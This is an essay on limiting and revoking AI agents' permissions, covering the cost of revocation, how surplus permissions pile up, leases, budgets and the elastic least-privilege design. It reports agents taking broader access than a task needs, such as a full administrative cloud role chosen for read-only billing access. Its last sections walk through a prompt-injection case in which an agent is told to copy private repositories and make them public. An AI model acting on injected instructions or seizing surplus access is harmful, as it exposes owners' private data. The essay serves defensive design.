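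A program that always answered "yes" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data allowed sharing. The model was right 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a participant's earlier decisions. Its accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points once it had seen the participant's answers to between one and four queries. The data excluded every answer that came with a request to ask again, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

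Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce what the user would have said. Since nearly all participants shared some data that the task didn't need, a program that imitates them will too. With all the available history, the model would have shared about 15% of the data that participants wanted to withhold. Wu and colleagues note that a complete system would need a way for users to revoke permissions and correct the assistant, but they leave its design to future work.

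### Should revoking be cheaper than granting?

European law already lets people reverse their consent to the use of personal data. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent" (GDPR-Text). A person can withdraw consent at any time and must be told of this right before consenting (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2026). Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

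The rule affects how companies may ask for consent. According to Manatt's *EDPB Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR*, the Board decided that scrolling through a web page can't count as consent, partly because it would be hard to offer an equally easy way to withdraw. National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows* reports that people must also be able to withdraw without detriment, such as a worse service. The "exit penalties" that Tomašev and colleagues would allow for people who withdraw from a market of agents are hard to reconcile with this requirement.

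Article 7(3) covers consent to the use of personal data, so it doesn't govern most of what a coding agent does. Applied to agent permissions, it would mean that revoking a permission should be no harder than granting it. There is a good argument for making it easier.

Someone who revokes a useful permission by mistake usually loses some time and has to grant it again, but someone who keeps a dangerous one may lose a database or a customer list. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence and effort to revoke a permission than to grant or keep one. Delay is also riskier during a revocation, because the agent can go on acting while people deliberate, whereas it can't do harm with a permission it hasn't yet been granted.

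The trial example doesn't fully support this argument. With G at 1 and R at 10, the owner needs a confidence of 0.625. Cutting G by 1 lowers this to 0.58, while cutting R by 1 lowers it only to 0.61, because she spends G every time and R only on agents that turn out to be bad. A designer who could remove one unit of effort from either side would therefore do better to remove it from granting. Revocation deserves priority for other reasons. Effort spent on granting can go into scrutinizing the agent, while effort spent finding the right menu to revoke a permission is wasted. Revoking also tends to involve more effort that a designer could remove. The way to make revoking easier than granting is to lower R, since raising G leads people to hoard permissions.

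A mistaken revocation sometimes does more than minor harm, because it can leave a job half done. Tomašev and colleagues count the waste from changing agents mid-task as a drawback of adapting. If the programmer revokes a permission only because the job has become unnecessary, she can let the assistant finish or reverse the current step first. If she suspects an attack, she should stop it at once and accept the half-finished work, which she can probably repair. She therefore needs to be able to choose between stopping the assistant immediately and letting it finish or reverse the step, though the button can be equally easy to press in both cases.

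A company's growing dependence on an agent also raises the cost, R, and is easier to overlook. On the first day, nobody notices if the agent stops. After a year, it may handle all the refunds, and the people who used to do them may have left. R was almost nothing at first but could now exceed the harm from a mediocre agent. If it does, the company will keep the agent, just as the owner in the example keeps a bad agent when R is above 50. Tomašev and colleagues propose, among other things, naming a backup agent in the original agreement and transferring the task to it automatically if the first one fails to deliver. That works only if the backup can do the job, so the company has to test it occasionally. The tests cost money, but without them the company may find it too expensive to use its right to revoke the grant.

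Attackers can also exploit easy revocation. For example, a thief could switch off the agent that watches for intruders. Tomašev and colleagues describe customers who falsely report that a competitor's agent has failed, to damage its reputation. With the paper's automatic alarm in place, a few dishonest reports could shut out a reliable agent. Revocation should therefore be easy for the owner and whoever she has named, but not for everyone who can file a complaint. She also needs a record of what she revoked so that she can restore it after a mistake. Restoring it should take the same authority as the original grant, or an attacker could undo a justified revocation.

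People will certainly grant more permissions if they know they can take them back, and the remaining worry is that they will do so carelessly. In the trial example, free revocation lowers the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.40, so more bad agents will get a trial. That is reasonable when a bad agent does 5 worth of damage before its owner stops it, but it would be careless to apply the same standard to every permission. If a bad agent could do 200 worth of damage in the first period, the owner would need a confidence of $201/210$, or about 0.96, even with free revocation. She should then limit the possible damage before the trial starts, for example by giving the agent one customer's records instead of all of them.

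## Why permissions accumulate

An owner can have a good reason for every grant and still end up with an agent that has far more permissions than it needs. Suppose the programmer gave her assistant write access to a repository in March to fix a build, access to her e-mail in April to answer a customer, and access to a second repository in May. By June the assistant may need only one of these, but it still has all three unless somebody has removed the other two.

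### How surplus permissions arise

People notice a missing permission because something fails. If the assistant can't write to a repository, GitHub returns an error, the work stops, and the programmer probably fixes the problem within the hour. If the assistant has write access it doesn't need, nothing fails, so she has no reason to open the settings page. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority persists because most people who hold it never use it. Someone who responds only to errors will therefore add permissions and never remove any.

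Grants also come in bundles, so some permissions are surplus from the first day. The classic GitHub token, for example, comes with 40 tools for a job that needs two. People choose bundles because a broad grant is sure to work and, as in the cost model, asking again takes effort. Agents can make the same choice when they set up access for others. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to provide read-only access to billing data, and Claude picked a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic check in Claude Code caught the mismatch.

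A user who tires of prompts may click "don't ask again", which turns her answer to one prompt into a rule with no end date. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had either chosen that option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an exception can spread without the user approving anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored earlier. Some of these studies find that routine interactions can gradually weaken an agent's confirmation checks. In one example, an agent comes to treat a stored preference for fast checkout, over many exchanges, as permission to buy things without asking. A list of permissions would not show this change. The survey also cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system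 had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation. Most of these entries are probably harmless, but a user who doesn't know about an exception can't withdraw it.

Permissions also accumulate because often nothing marks the end of a task. The programmer thinks about permissions at the start, because the assistant can't work without them. When the build passes, she closes the window, and GitHub gets no signal that the assistant has finished. Companies have such a signal for staff, since somebody has to stop paying an employee who leaves. An agent that started afresh for every task would lose its permissions, but many agents now keep credentials from one session to the next. Ding and colleagues warn that a cached credential can go on working long after the user meant it to lapse.

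Even an owner who does look at the list will find it hard to prove that the agent no longer needs a permission. Say the assistant has not used one for 90 days. It may still need it for the annual accounts, or to restore a backup after a failure. If the need comes up at random, once a year on average, the chance of seeing no use in 90 days is

$$e^{-90/365} \approx 0.78,$$

so a quiet quarter is weak evidence. The consequences for the person deciding are also lopsided. If she removes the permission and the year-end job fails, everyone will know whose fault it was. If she leaves it and a thief uses it eighteen months later, probably nobody will remember that she once had the chance to remove it.

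Evidence that an agent used a permission can mislead her too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases. So even when a log records that an agent used its write access, the agent may not have needed it.

### A model of the stock

We can use a simple new model to estimate how many surplus permissions to expect. An owner grants $g$ permissions a month. The agent needs each one for $m$ months on average, and somebody removes it an average of $s$ months after the need ends.

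In a steady state, permissions leave each stage as fast as they enter it. The number in a stage is then the rate of arrival times the average time spent there, a result that queueing theorists call Little's law. The agent therefore holds

$$gm \text{ needed permissions} \quad\text{and}\quad gs \text{ surplus ones.}$$

With $g = 3$, $m = 2$ and $s = 6$, the agent holds 6 needed permissions and 18 surplus ones, so only a quarter of its permissions are useful. In general, the useful share is $m/(m+s)$, which does not depend on $g$. An owner who grants half as many permissions therefore halves the surplus but leaves the useful share unchanged.

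If nobody ever removes anything, there is no steady state. After $t$ months, the owner has granted $gt$ permissions. Once the first needs have had time to end, the agent needs about $gm$ of these, so the surplus is roughly

$$g(t - m),$$

and it grows by $g$ every month without limit. With the same numbers, it reaches 30 after a year and 102 after three years.

Faster removal reduces the number of surplus permissions, $gs$, however long the agent needs each one, because $gs$ does not depend on $m$. Cutting $s$ from six months to three removes nine surplus permissions, whether the agent needs a typical permission for two months or two years.

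Bundles change the result. Suppose each needed permission brings $k$ others that the agent never needs, and the owner eventually removes the whole bundle together. The extra permissions are surplus for the full $m + s$ months, so the total surplus is

$$gs + gk(m + s).$$

If each needed permission comes with one extra, the surplus rises from 18 to 42. Even if the owner removed every bundle the moment its task ended, the agent would still hold $gkm$ surplus permissions while working, or 6 in this example. Only narrower grants can reduce that remaining surplus.

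The average $s$ also obscures the permissions that nobody ever finds. If an owner removes 90% of surplus permissions within a month but always misses the other 10%, such as tokens in forgotten files, the missed ones accumulate at 0.3 a month for as long as she keeps granting permissions. Removing the others faster doesn't change this. PocketOS lost its database through a token of this kind.

### What the measurements show

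The best-known measurement of how many permissions cloud accounts use comes from the 2023 edition of Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. It found that in their daily functions, human and machine identities use just 1% of the permissions granted to them, according to ITPro's *Multi-cloud ‘over-permissioning’ causing cyber risk headaches for businesses* (2023). Parkinson and colleagues repeat the 1% figure. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) found that 2% of permissions were used.

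It is believable that these figures are all low, but the exact numbers are hard to interpret. The 2024 report covers 209 million identities in Microsoft customers' clouds, and gives 2% as the share of "the 51,000 permissions granted to those identities" that was used. That many identities must hold far more than 51,000 grants in total, so 51,000 is presumably the number of kinds of permission. It is unclear whether all the identities together used 2% of these kinds, or each used 2% of its own permissions on average.

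Very powerful accounts, whether few or many, can also lower an average usage rate, because an account with tens of thousands of permissions will show a rate near zero however busy it is. In a summary of its findings, Microsoft (2024) says that more than half of cloud identities had access to all permissions and resources. "Daily functions" leave out the yearly and emergency jobs for which people keep some permissions on purpose.

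Microsoft also sells a permissions product, and Simons (2023), the vice president who announced the 2023 report, offered readers a free risk assessment through it. The figure may still be correct, but this is a reason to want an independent one.

The stock model suggests where most of the unused 99% came from, if use stands in for need. If slow removal were the only cause, a useful share of 1% would require $s = 99m$. With needs that last two months, surplus permissions would have to last more than 16 years, which is longer than many cloud accounts have existed. Bundles explain the low share much more easily. With $m$ at 2 and $s$ at 6 as before, 24 unneeded permissions for every needed one would bring the share down to 1%. The classic GitHub token comes close, with 19 unneeded tools for each one the summary task needs.

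A second measurement, also mentioned earlier, comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 GitHub repositories. The researchers found that 99.8% of the workflows were over-privileged, with read and write access to the repository instead of read access alone. The sample is large and the researchers had no product to promote, but the figure doesn't show how much excess access each workflow had. A share so close to 100% also suggests a default setting that hardly anyone changed, rather than hundreds of thousands of separate misjudgements. GitHub has encouraged better habits since then, so the share may be lower today.

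Neither measurement follows an account over time, and a workflow that had too much access when its author wrote it has not accumulated anything. The figures are therefore good evidence that over-privilege is widespread, and fairly good evidence that bundles and defaults cause much of it, but they provide little evidence of how fast permissions accumulate after tasks end. Estimating $s$ would require recording when an agent last needed each permission and when its owner removed it.

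### From approving to monitoring

Users who stop approving an agent's actions one by one may be letting its permissions gradually expand, or they may have found a better way to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides relevant evidence on how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience.

gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises the main figures. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while for users with 750 or more the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to the user.) Meanwhile, the very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three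 months. Anthropic points out that this growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation.

The rise in interruptions is the best argument that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt than someone who lets it run and has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users evidently do step in, which makes this a sensible way to supervise work that they can undo. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the agent actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as messages to outsiders. Users may also lose little protection by letting the agent run, because people catch few dangerous commands in prompts.

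But people also interrupt for reasons other than safety, such as when the agent has misunderstood them or is taking too long. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which would have been too late for a deletion that took nine seconds. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may or may not have been watching carefully.

The comparison between new and experienced users also has a weakness. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by the time the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have left. Anthropic also notes, in text that The Greek Courier (2026) republished, that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change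 may be users setting the product up the way they already wanted it.

Whether auto-approval is creep depends largely on whether it outlasts the session. A programmer who turns it on for an afternoon, watches the work, and starts the next day without it has made a temporary exception. If she writes a rule into her settings file, she has created a standing permission that also applies when she isn't watching. According to Anthropic's August figures, about half of Claude Code's command-line users have written such rules. The move towards monitoring seems reasonable for recoverable work, but the rules it leaves behind are creep.

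### Growth that a list of permissions does not show

An agent's effective authority can also grow while its own list of permissions stays almost the same. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons why reviewing permissions one at a time can miss this. An agent may be able to approve other people's access without having any access itself. It may also be able to influence others and so use their permissions.

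In one of Parisel's invented examples, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads the evidence and writes its decision to another queue, which controls whether the requester gets access to a software release. Each permission seems necessary for the job, but together they let the requester write the evidence for its own approval. If an attacker injected an instruction into the requester, that instruction could reach the decider through the review queue.

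To find such arrangements automatically, Parisel places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, then divisions, departments and so on down to single resources. The distance between permissions on two different resources is

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D + 1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and $F$ is a number from 1 to 2 that increases with how sensitive they are. Wire transfers in Finance and a release manifest in Engineering have only the Operations division in common, at depth 1. With $F$ at 1.75, they are $1.75/8$, or about 0.22, apart. Two equally sensitive resources in the same small team, at depth 3, are only about 0.014 apart.

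One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel links two such agents when their permissions also reach far enough across the company, meaning the largest relevant distance meets or exceeds a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything it may do plus everything the agents it can reach through these links may do.

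A small change to an agent's permissions can have a large effect on this measure. Suppose agent A has five permissions and agent B has eight different ones, including permission to read a certain queue. If someone then lets A write to that queue, A has only six permissions, but its effective autonomy grows from five to 14 if the link passes the threshold. Removing one surplus permission from A could likewise undo more growth than removing several from B.

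Parisel calls this a worst case. A link means that A might influence B, but does not show that A can make B do anything in particular. The paper has no measurements from a real company, and somebody has to choose the sensitivity multipliers and thresholds.

Because the test uses distance, it can also miss cases of self-approval. In the example with the two queues, the software draws the link from requester to decider only because they also hold permissions on distant resources, a market-risk report and a deployment policy. If the decider could not read the deployment policy, the largest relevant distance would fall to about 0.05, below the example's threshold of about 0.22. The test would then no longer flag the requester, which could still write the evidence for its own approval. A company can lower the threshold to catch such cases, but it will then have more links to examine. Checking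 for self-approval regardless of distance seems better.

The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, which a person might be able to think through. Fifty agents form 2,450, which is too many for a person, so this part of the work needs software.

### Periodic access reviews

Researchers have paid much more attention to what agents accumulate than to how they give it up. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by which stages in the life of an agent's stored state they address. Of these, 269 address retrieving stored state and 200 address writing it, while 88 address auditing it, 66 forgetting it and 27 rolling it back. They also recorded six properties of stored state. The rarest was authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action, which 72 works address.

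They conclude that there are ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them expire. This is their interpretation, because the counts cover stages and properties, not revocation mechanisms. The sample is also incomplete, and a second coder who labelled 236 of the works agreed only moderately well with the first (0.82 for stages and 0.74 for properties). But most of the search rounds specifically targeted subjects like authority, deletion and rollback, so a neutral search would probably have found an even smaller share.

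Organisations mostly rely on an older remedy, the periodic access review. Every quarter or year, a manager goes through a list of who may do what and confirms or removes each permission. Parkinson and colleagues remark that in the systems agents run on, this happens "periodically, if at all".

The stock model can show what such reviews achieve. Suppose a review takes place every $P$ months and removes each surplus permission with probability $c$. A permission that becomes surplus at a random time waits $P/2$ months on average for the next review. If the reviewer misses it, it waits another $P$ months, and so on. Its average survival is

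$$s = \frac{P}{2} + P \cdot \frac{1 - c}{c} = P\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

| Time between reviews | Share of surplus removed each time | Average survival (s) | Surplus permissions if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | All | 6 months | 18 |
| 12 months | Half | 18 months | 54 |
| 3 months | All | 1.5 months | 4.5 |
| 3 months | Half | 4.5 months | 13.5 |
| 3 months | A quarter | 10.5 months | 31.5 |

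A perfect annual review would leave the surplus of 18 in the first example. A quarterly review that catches only a quarter of the surplus leaves a larger one, even with four times as many meetings. So how well reviewers judge the permissions matters at least as much as how often they meet.

Reviewers may judge permissions poorly. A reviewer with 300 lines to confirm has much the same incentive to say yes as a programmer facing her fiftieth approval prompt. If reviewers removed only 13.6% of surplus permissions, the rate at which the paid professionals in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, a quarterly review would leave about 62 of them. This is only an illustration, because reading a list is a different job from answering a prompt. The formula is also optimistic because it treats each review as a fresh chance, when a permission that nobody understood in March will probably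 still be unclear in June.

Reviews fit employees better than agents. If quarterly reviews removed every unneeded permission, an employee who stayed in a role for 36 months would keep its permissions for an average of 1.5 months after leaving, so she would need them for 96% of the time she held them. Under the same reviews, an agent that needed write access for 20 minutes would hold it for about six and a half weeks on average, needing it for around 0.03% of that time. Weekly reviews would still be far too infrequent. Permissions needed this briefly have to end when the task ends, which is the purpose of automatic expiry.

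Software can improve a review by showing the manager which permissions the agent has used. Cloud providers already offer this, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest an audit that would flag baseline permissions for removal if an agent has not used them over a set period. This works well for most of a large bundle, since nobody has to think about each of 38 tools that the agent has never used. It works less well for permissions that are rarely used but important, and for those that an agent uses out of habit when a weaker tool would do.

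If the log doesn't show whether the agent needs a permission, the owner can suspend it and see whether anything breaks. She doesn't have to prove in advance that the agent can do without it, as long as she can restore it in a minute. This is unsuitable for permissions that the agent needs only in an emergency, such as permission to restore a backup, because the error would come during the emergency. She should put those on a short list with a named person responsible for each.

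Reviews are still useful for questions that don't come up in any single task. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using audits to identify permissions that an agent keeps requesting and that could be added to its baseline, but they warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to over-entitlement. Someone therefore has to review the total periodically. The same review can cover who can approve whose access and which agents can write to what other agents read, provided the manager has a map of these links as well as a list of permissions.

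## Permissions that return by themselves

If an agent needs write access for 20 minutes and only a person can take it away, the agent will often keep it for weeks. The alternative is to make permissions expire unless they are renewed. In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to give each agent a stable identity and a minimal baseline of permissions, grant more only while a workflow needs them, and return the agent to its baseline automatically afterwards. Microsoft warned that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

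### Leases

Leases began as a way to manage copies of files. In the 1980s, a workstation often kept a copy of a file from a central server, because fetching it again for every use was slow. The copy went out of date as soon as somebody changed the original. The workstation could check with the server before every use, but that lost much of the speed gained by keeping a copy. Alternatively, the server could contact the workstation and wait for its reply before letting anyone change the file, but then a crashed workstation could block the change indefinitely.

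In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed a time limit on a server's promise that nobody can change a file without a workstation's approval. While the promise lasts, for example ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. If the workstation crashes, the server waits until the time runs out before accepting a change. A crash or a lost message therefore causes a short delay but never an inconsistent file, as long as the clocks are reasonably accurate. A permission lease restricts its holder instead of everyone else, but it has the same advantage, because whoever granted it regains control without having to reach the holder.

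Suppose the workstation uses the file at random times, at an average rate $R$, and each lease lasts for a time $t$. After the use that starts a lease, $Rt$ more uses follow during it on average. The workstation therefore has to contact the server for only a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + Rt}$$

of its uses. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, $R$ was 0.864 a second, so a ten-second lease cut these requests to about 10% of the original number. The server's total load was then within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never ended. The measurements came from a single client recompiling one program, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the formula shows why even short leases save so much.

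A lease works for an agent too. If the programmer's assistant needs write access every two minutes on average during a repair, a 20-minute lease replaces eleven requests with one. A standing permission would save only that one remaining request, and the assistant would keep write access until somebody removed it.

Designers who find constant checks too slow are tempted to switch to grants that never expire. Andrew, a file system of the time, checked with the server whenever a program opened a file. These checks overloaded the server, so the next version in effect used leases without an end. The tradeoff was that a workstation that lost its connection could work with old data for up to ten minutes. Someone who answers an agent's prompts for weeks and then allows every command has made much the same tradeoff.

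A workstation can also renew its leases before they expire, which avoids a delay at the next use. Gray and Cheriton point out that an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is using. Software that renews a permission this way turns it back into a standing permission.

### Automatic reset on Android

Android removes the permissions that a user granted an app through prompts if she hasn't used the app for a few months (at least three, according to 9to5Google). The limit is the same for every app. As Visontay and Jiang (2021) explain in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, the feature arrived in Android 11. Google switched it on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later, and from December 2021 extended it to phones running versions as old as Android 6.

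Many users would not remove these permissions themselves. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of the end-user participants did not know how to remove a permission, and some participants worried that removing one would make the app crash.

*What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reports that Android reset permissions for 8.5 million apps over 14 days. This presumably counts copies on individual phones, since even a research archive of Android software contains only about six million distinct apps. Software can therefore remove many unused permissions without anyone deciding on each one, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm this prevented or how many users had to grant the permissions again.

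The rule would work less well for agents. It depends on whether the user opens the app, so an app she opens every day can keep access to her contacts even if it hasn't read them for years. An agent in daily use would never lose a permission under it. Developers can also ask users to switch the reset off for apps that work mainly in the background, and many agents work that way.

The reset also does not stop an app from gaining permissions while it is in use. Android puts related permissions into groups, and a user who has approved one gets no prompt when an update adds another from the same group. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 2.2 million apps with more than one version and found that 17% had gained permissions this way.

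### Permissions worked out from the task

Somebody still has to decide which permissions a lease includes. In September 2026, Noyan tested software that makes this decision from the text of each task. The agent and its credentials would exist only for that task, so nothing would carry over to the next one.

The software grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- A *role ceiling* lists everything that agents in a particular department may ever use.
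- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- Prohibition rules remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy lets that department combine them.

Noyan used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed the fewest permissions, out of 15, that would be enough. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It gives each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions need a higher score.

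The table compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that saw six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

| Classifier | Tasks given a permission they did not need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained for the job | 23% | 21% |

To measure the effect on security, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 across all 15. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this weight. Adding the classifier, at somewhat stricter settings than in the table, raised this to 84.4%. The average task was left with permissions weighing 4.85, of which about 0.5 was unnecessary.

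But a system that granted nothing would remove 100%, so the figure means little without the rate at which necessary permissions were withheld. The combined system withheld at least one in 23% of tasks. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a necessary permission and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. No setting of RoBERTa or Claude Haiku met both conditions.

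Some errors came from the list of permissions, not the classifier. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and it covers harmless tables as well as sensitive ones. A better classifier can't separate the two if the list has only one permission for both. Noyan suggests splitting that permission by sensitivity.

The prohibition rules added nothing while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier, so that each agent got its whole role ceiling, the rules cut the weighted total by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments. They also blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 6% to 31% of the tasks in those departments. The software blocked 56 of these only because the role included both permissions in the forbidden pair, although the task did not use both. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission.

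All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the test can't show how often an attacker could trick the classifier. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments. Even an accurate classifier decides before the work begins, when nobody knows where the fault in a failing build is. The agent needs a way to request more permissions later, with a limit on what it can request.

### Risk tokens and budgets

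Charging for extra requests is one way to allow them without approving each one. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed this for classified documents in 2004. According to The Washington Times (2004), the group wanted access to depend on the risk of each transaction, and thought it less risky to show someone a document once on a secure screen than to hand over a paper copy.

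Parkinson and colleagues, who trace their own design to this report, describe its *risk tokens*, which employees would exchange for access. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and employees might get new ones every year.

*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to systems that assign permissions by role. Users pay for permissions from a limited budget, and can get permissions outside their role at a higher price. This suits a hospital, which can't deny a doctor a patient's record just because nobody foresaw that she would need it. Even a user whose role permits access to every record can't copy the whole database, because her budget would run out first. Powerful roles cost more to use, so users also have a reason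 to choose weaker ones.

Exceptions easily become routine when nothing limits their use. Salim and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals that let about 74% of staff override a refusal of access to a record. These overrides accounted for 17% of all record accesses. Over one month, staff used the override on 54% of the active records they opened, which produced too many exceptions for anyone to check.

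Budgets had drawbacks for people. Users had to think about prices while doing their jobs, and might spend whatever was left before a budget period ended. They would save only if they worried about an audit. Parkinson and colleagues argue that software can compare prices at every step without getting tired. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter software, so the system has to enforce the budget.

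### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues combined budgets with leases in a design they call *elastic least privilege*. An agent's permissions can expand when a task needs more and then return to the baseline. The owner also sets an *envelope*, the most access the agent can get without a policy change. The organisation's security team sets a *ceiling*, which forbids certain operations or combinations of them whatever the agent's budget.

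A program called the issuer applies these rules and hands out short-lived credentials. The agent can see what each permission would cost and what its unused permissions are costing. It can return any permission early, but it can't change the rules.

The agent pays by the minute for everything above its baseline. As described earlier, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. If $w_g$ is the weight of permission $g$, the cost per minute is

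$$\rho = \sigma \sum_g q_g w_g,$$

where $q_g$ is a surcharge for repeated requests and $\sigma$ depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If the session already has a share $\phi$ of that combination, then

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 - \phi}.$$

In the examples below, the forbidden combination is again untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. One of these properties therefore gives a $\sigma$ of 1.5, and two give 3. Because the price depends on everything the agent holds at the time, assembling a dangerous combination in small steps saves nothing.

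A session keeps each property after the permission that introduced it ends. An agent that has read private code may still have that code in its context, so the session counts as having sensitive data until the context is gone.

Stronger permissions have shorter leases. A lease can last at most $60/w$ minutes, which gives an hour for reading, 20 minutes for writing and just under seven minutes for administering.

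The agent pays from a budget $b$, which refills at a rate $r$ until it reaches a maximum. While the budget is neither full nor empty, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = r - \rho.$$

Before the issuer grants a request, it checks whether the budget could cover the new total cost for ten minutes without a refill. If not, the issuer sends the request to the owner, who can approve extra credit for that purpose only. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

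The surcharge makes a burst of requests expensive. For a request at time $t_g$, it is

$$q_g = 1 + \lambda \sum_j 2^{-(t_g - t_j)/T},$$

where the $t_j$ are the times of all earlier requests, including refused ones. In the examples, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and $T$ is 30 minutes. A request made a moment ago therefore adds about 25% to the price of the next, and one made half an hour ago adds 12.5%.

The baseline can also change, but only slowly, through the audits mentioned earlier. Before an audit proposes adding a permission to the baseline, it counts how many of the agent's recent tasks leased that permission. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission but not that holding it permanently is safe.

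### A repair and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with two examples. They chose the numbers to make the rules easy to see and ran a short simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. No real agent took part, so the examples can't show how agents would behave under these rules.

The user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public one, D, and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read issues on A and D, which count as untrusted input because anyone can post them. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

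At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A:

1. The agent asks to read A's code. With one of the three properties present, this costs 1.5 units a minute, or 9 for the six minutes it takes to find the fault.
2. At minute 46, it asks for write access as well. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so the total rises to 14 units a minute, including a small surcharge. Six minutes cost 84.
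3. At minute 52, it has saved the fix to the repository and gives both permissions back, having spent 93 units.

If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have been charged 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the difference comes from returning the permissions early. If the agent had asked for both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144. Reading first saves the other 51 units, even after the 12-unit surcharge for asking twice.

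The budget doesn't force the agent to choose the cheaper plan, since it can easily pay 240 out of 600. The price matters only if the agent takes it into account, and the next section considers whether it does.

In the attack, the agent is summarising issues in D when it reads an injected instruction to copy code from the user's private repositories and make it public. Starting at minute 92, it asks every minute for permission to read another of these repositories. The requests add little to the total cost at first, but private code is sensitive data, so $\sigma$ is 3, and the surcharge grows with every request. By the eighth repository, the total cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

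The budget can't cover a ninth repository. The issuer combines that request and the next 21 into one question for the owner, who sees an agent asking for access to 22 private repositories to summarise issues. The question times out after half an hour. Meanwhile, just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories.

At minute 96, the agent also tries to open a pull request in D, where it could publish the code. This would add the third property, so the issuer refuses. It refuses again at minute 125. By then the agent can no longer access any private repository, but the session still counts as having sensitive data.

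The ceiling prevented the disclosure. The budget only limited the agent to eight of the 48 private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, and a program can copy a repository much faster than that. If the agent had found a way to send data out that the issuer didn't know about, it could have leaked the code from all eight.

### What the issuer can guarantee

Parkinson and colleagues state four guarantees:

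1. No session ever holds a combination that the ceiling forbids, whatever the budget.
2. Over any period, the weight of the agent's extra permissions, multiplied by the minutes it holds them, can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any credit the owner approved.
3. If the agent gets no new grants, it returns to its baseline when its longest lease ends or its budget runs out, allowing for any delay in revocation.
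4. All of this holds whatever the model does, even if it ignores the prices or follows an injected instruction.

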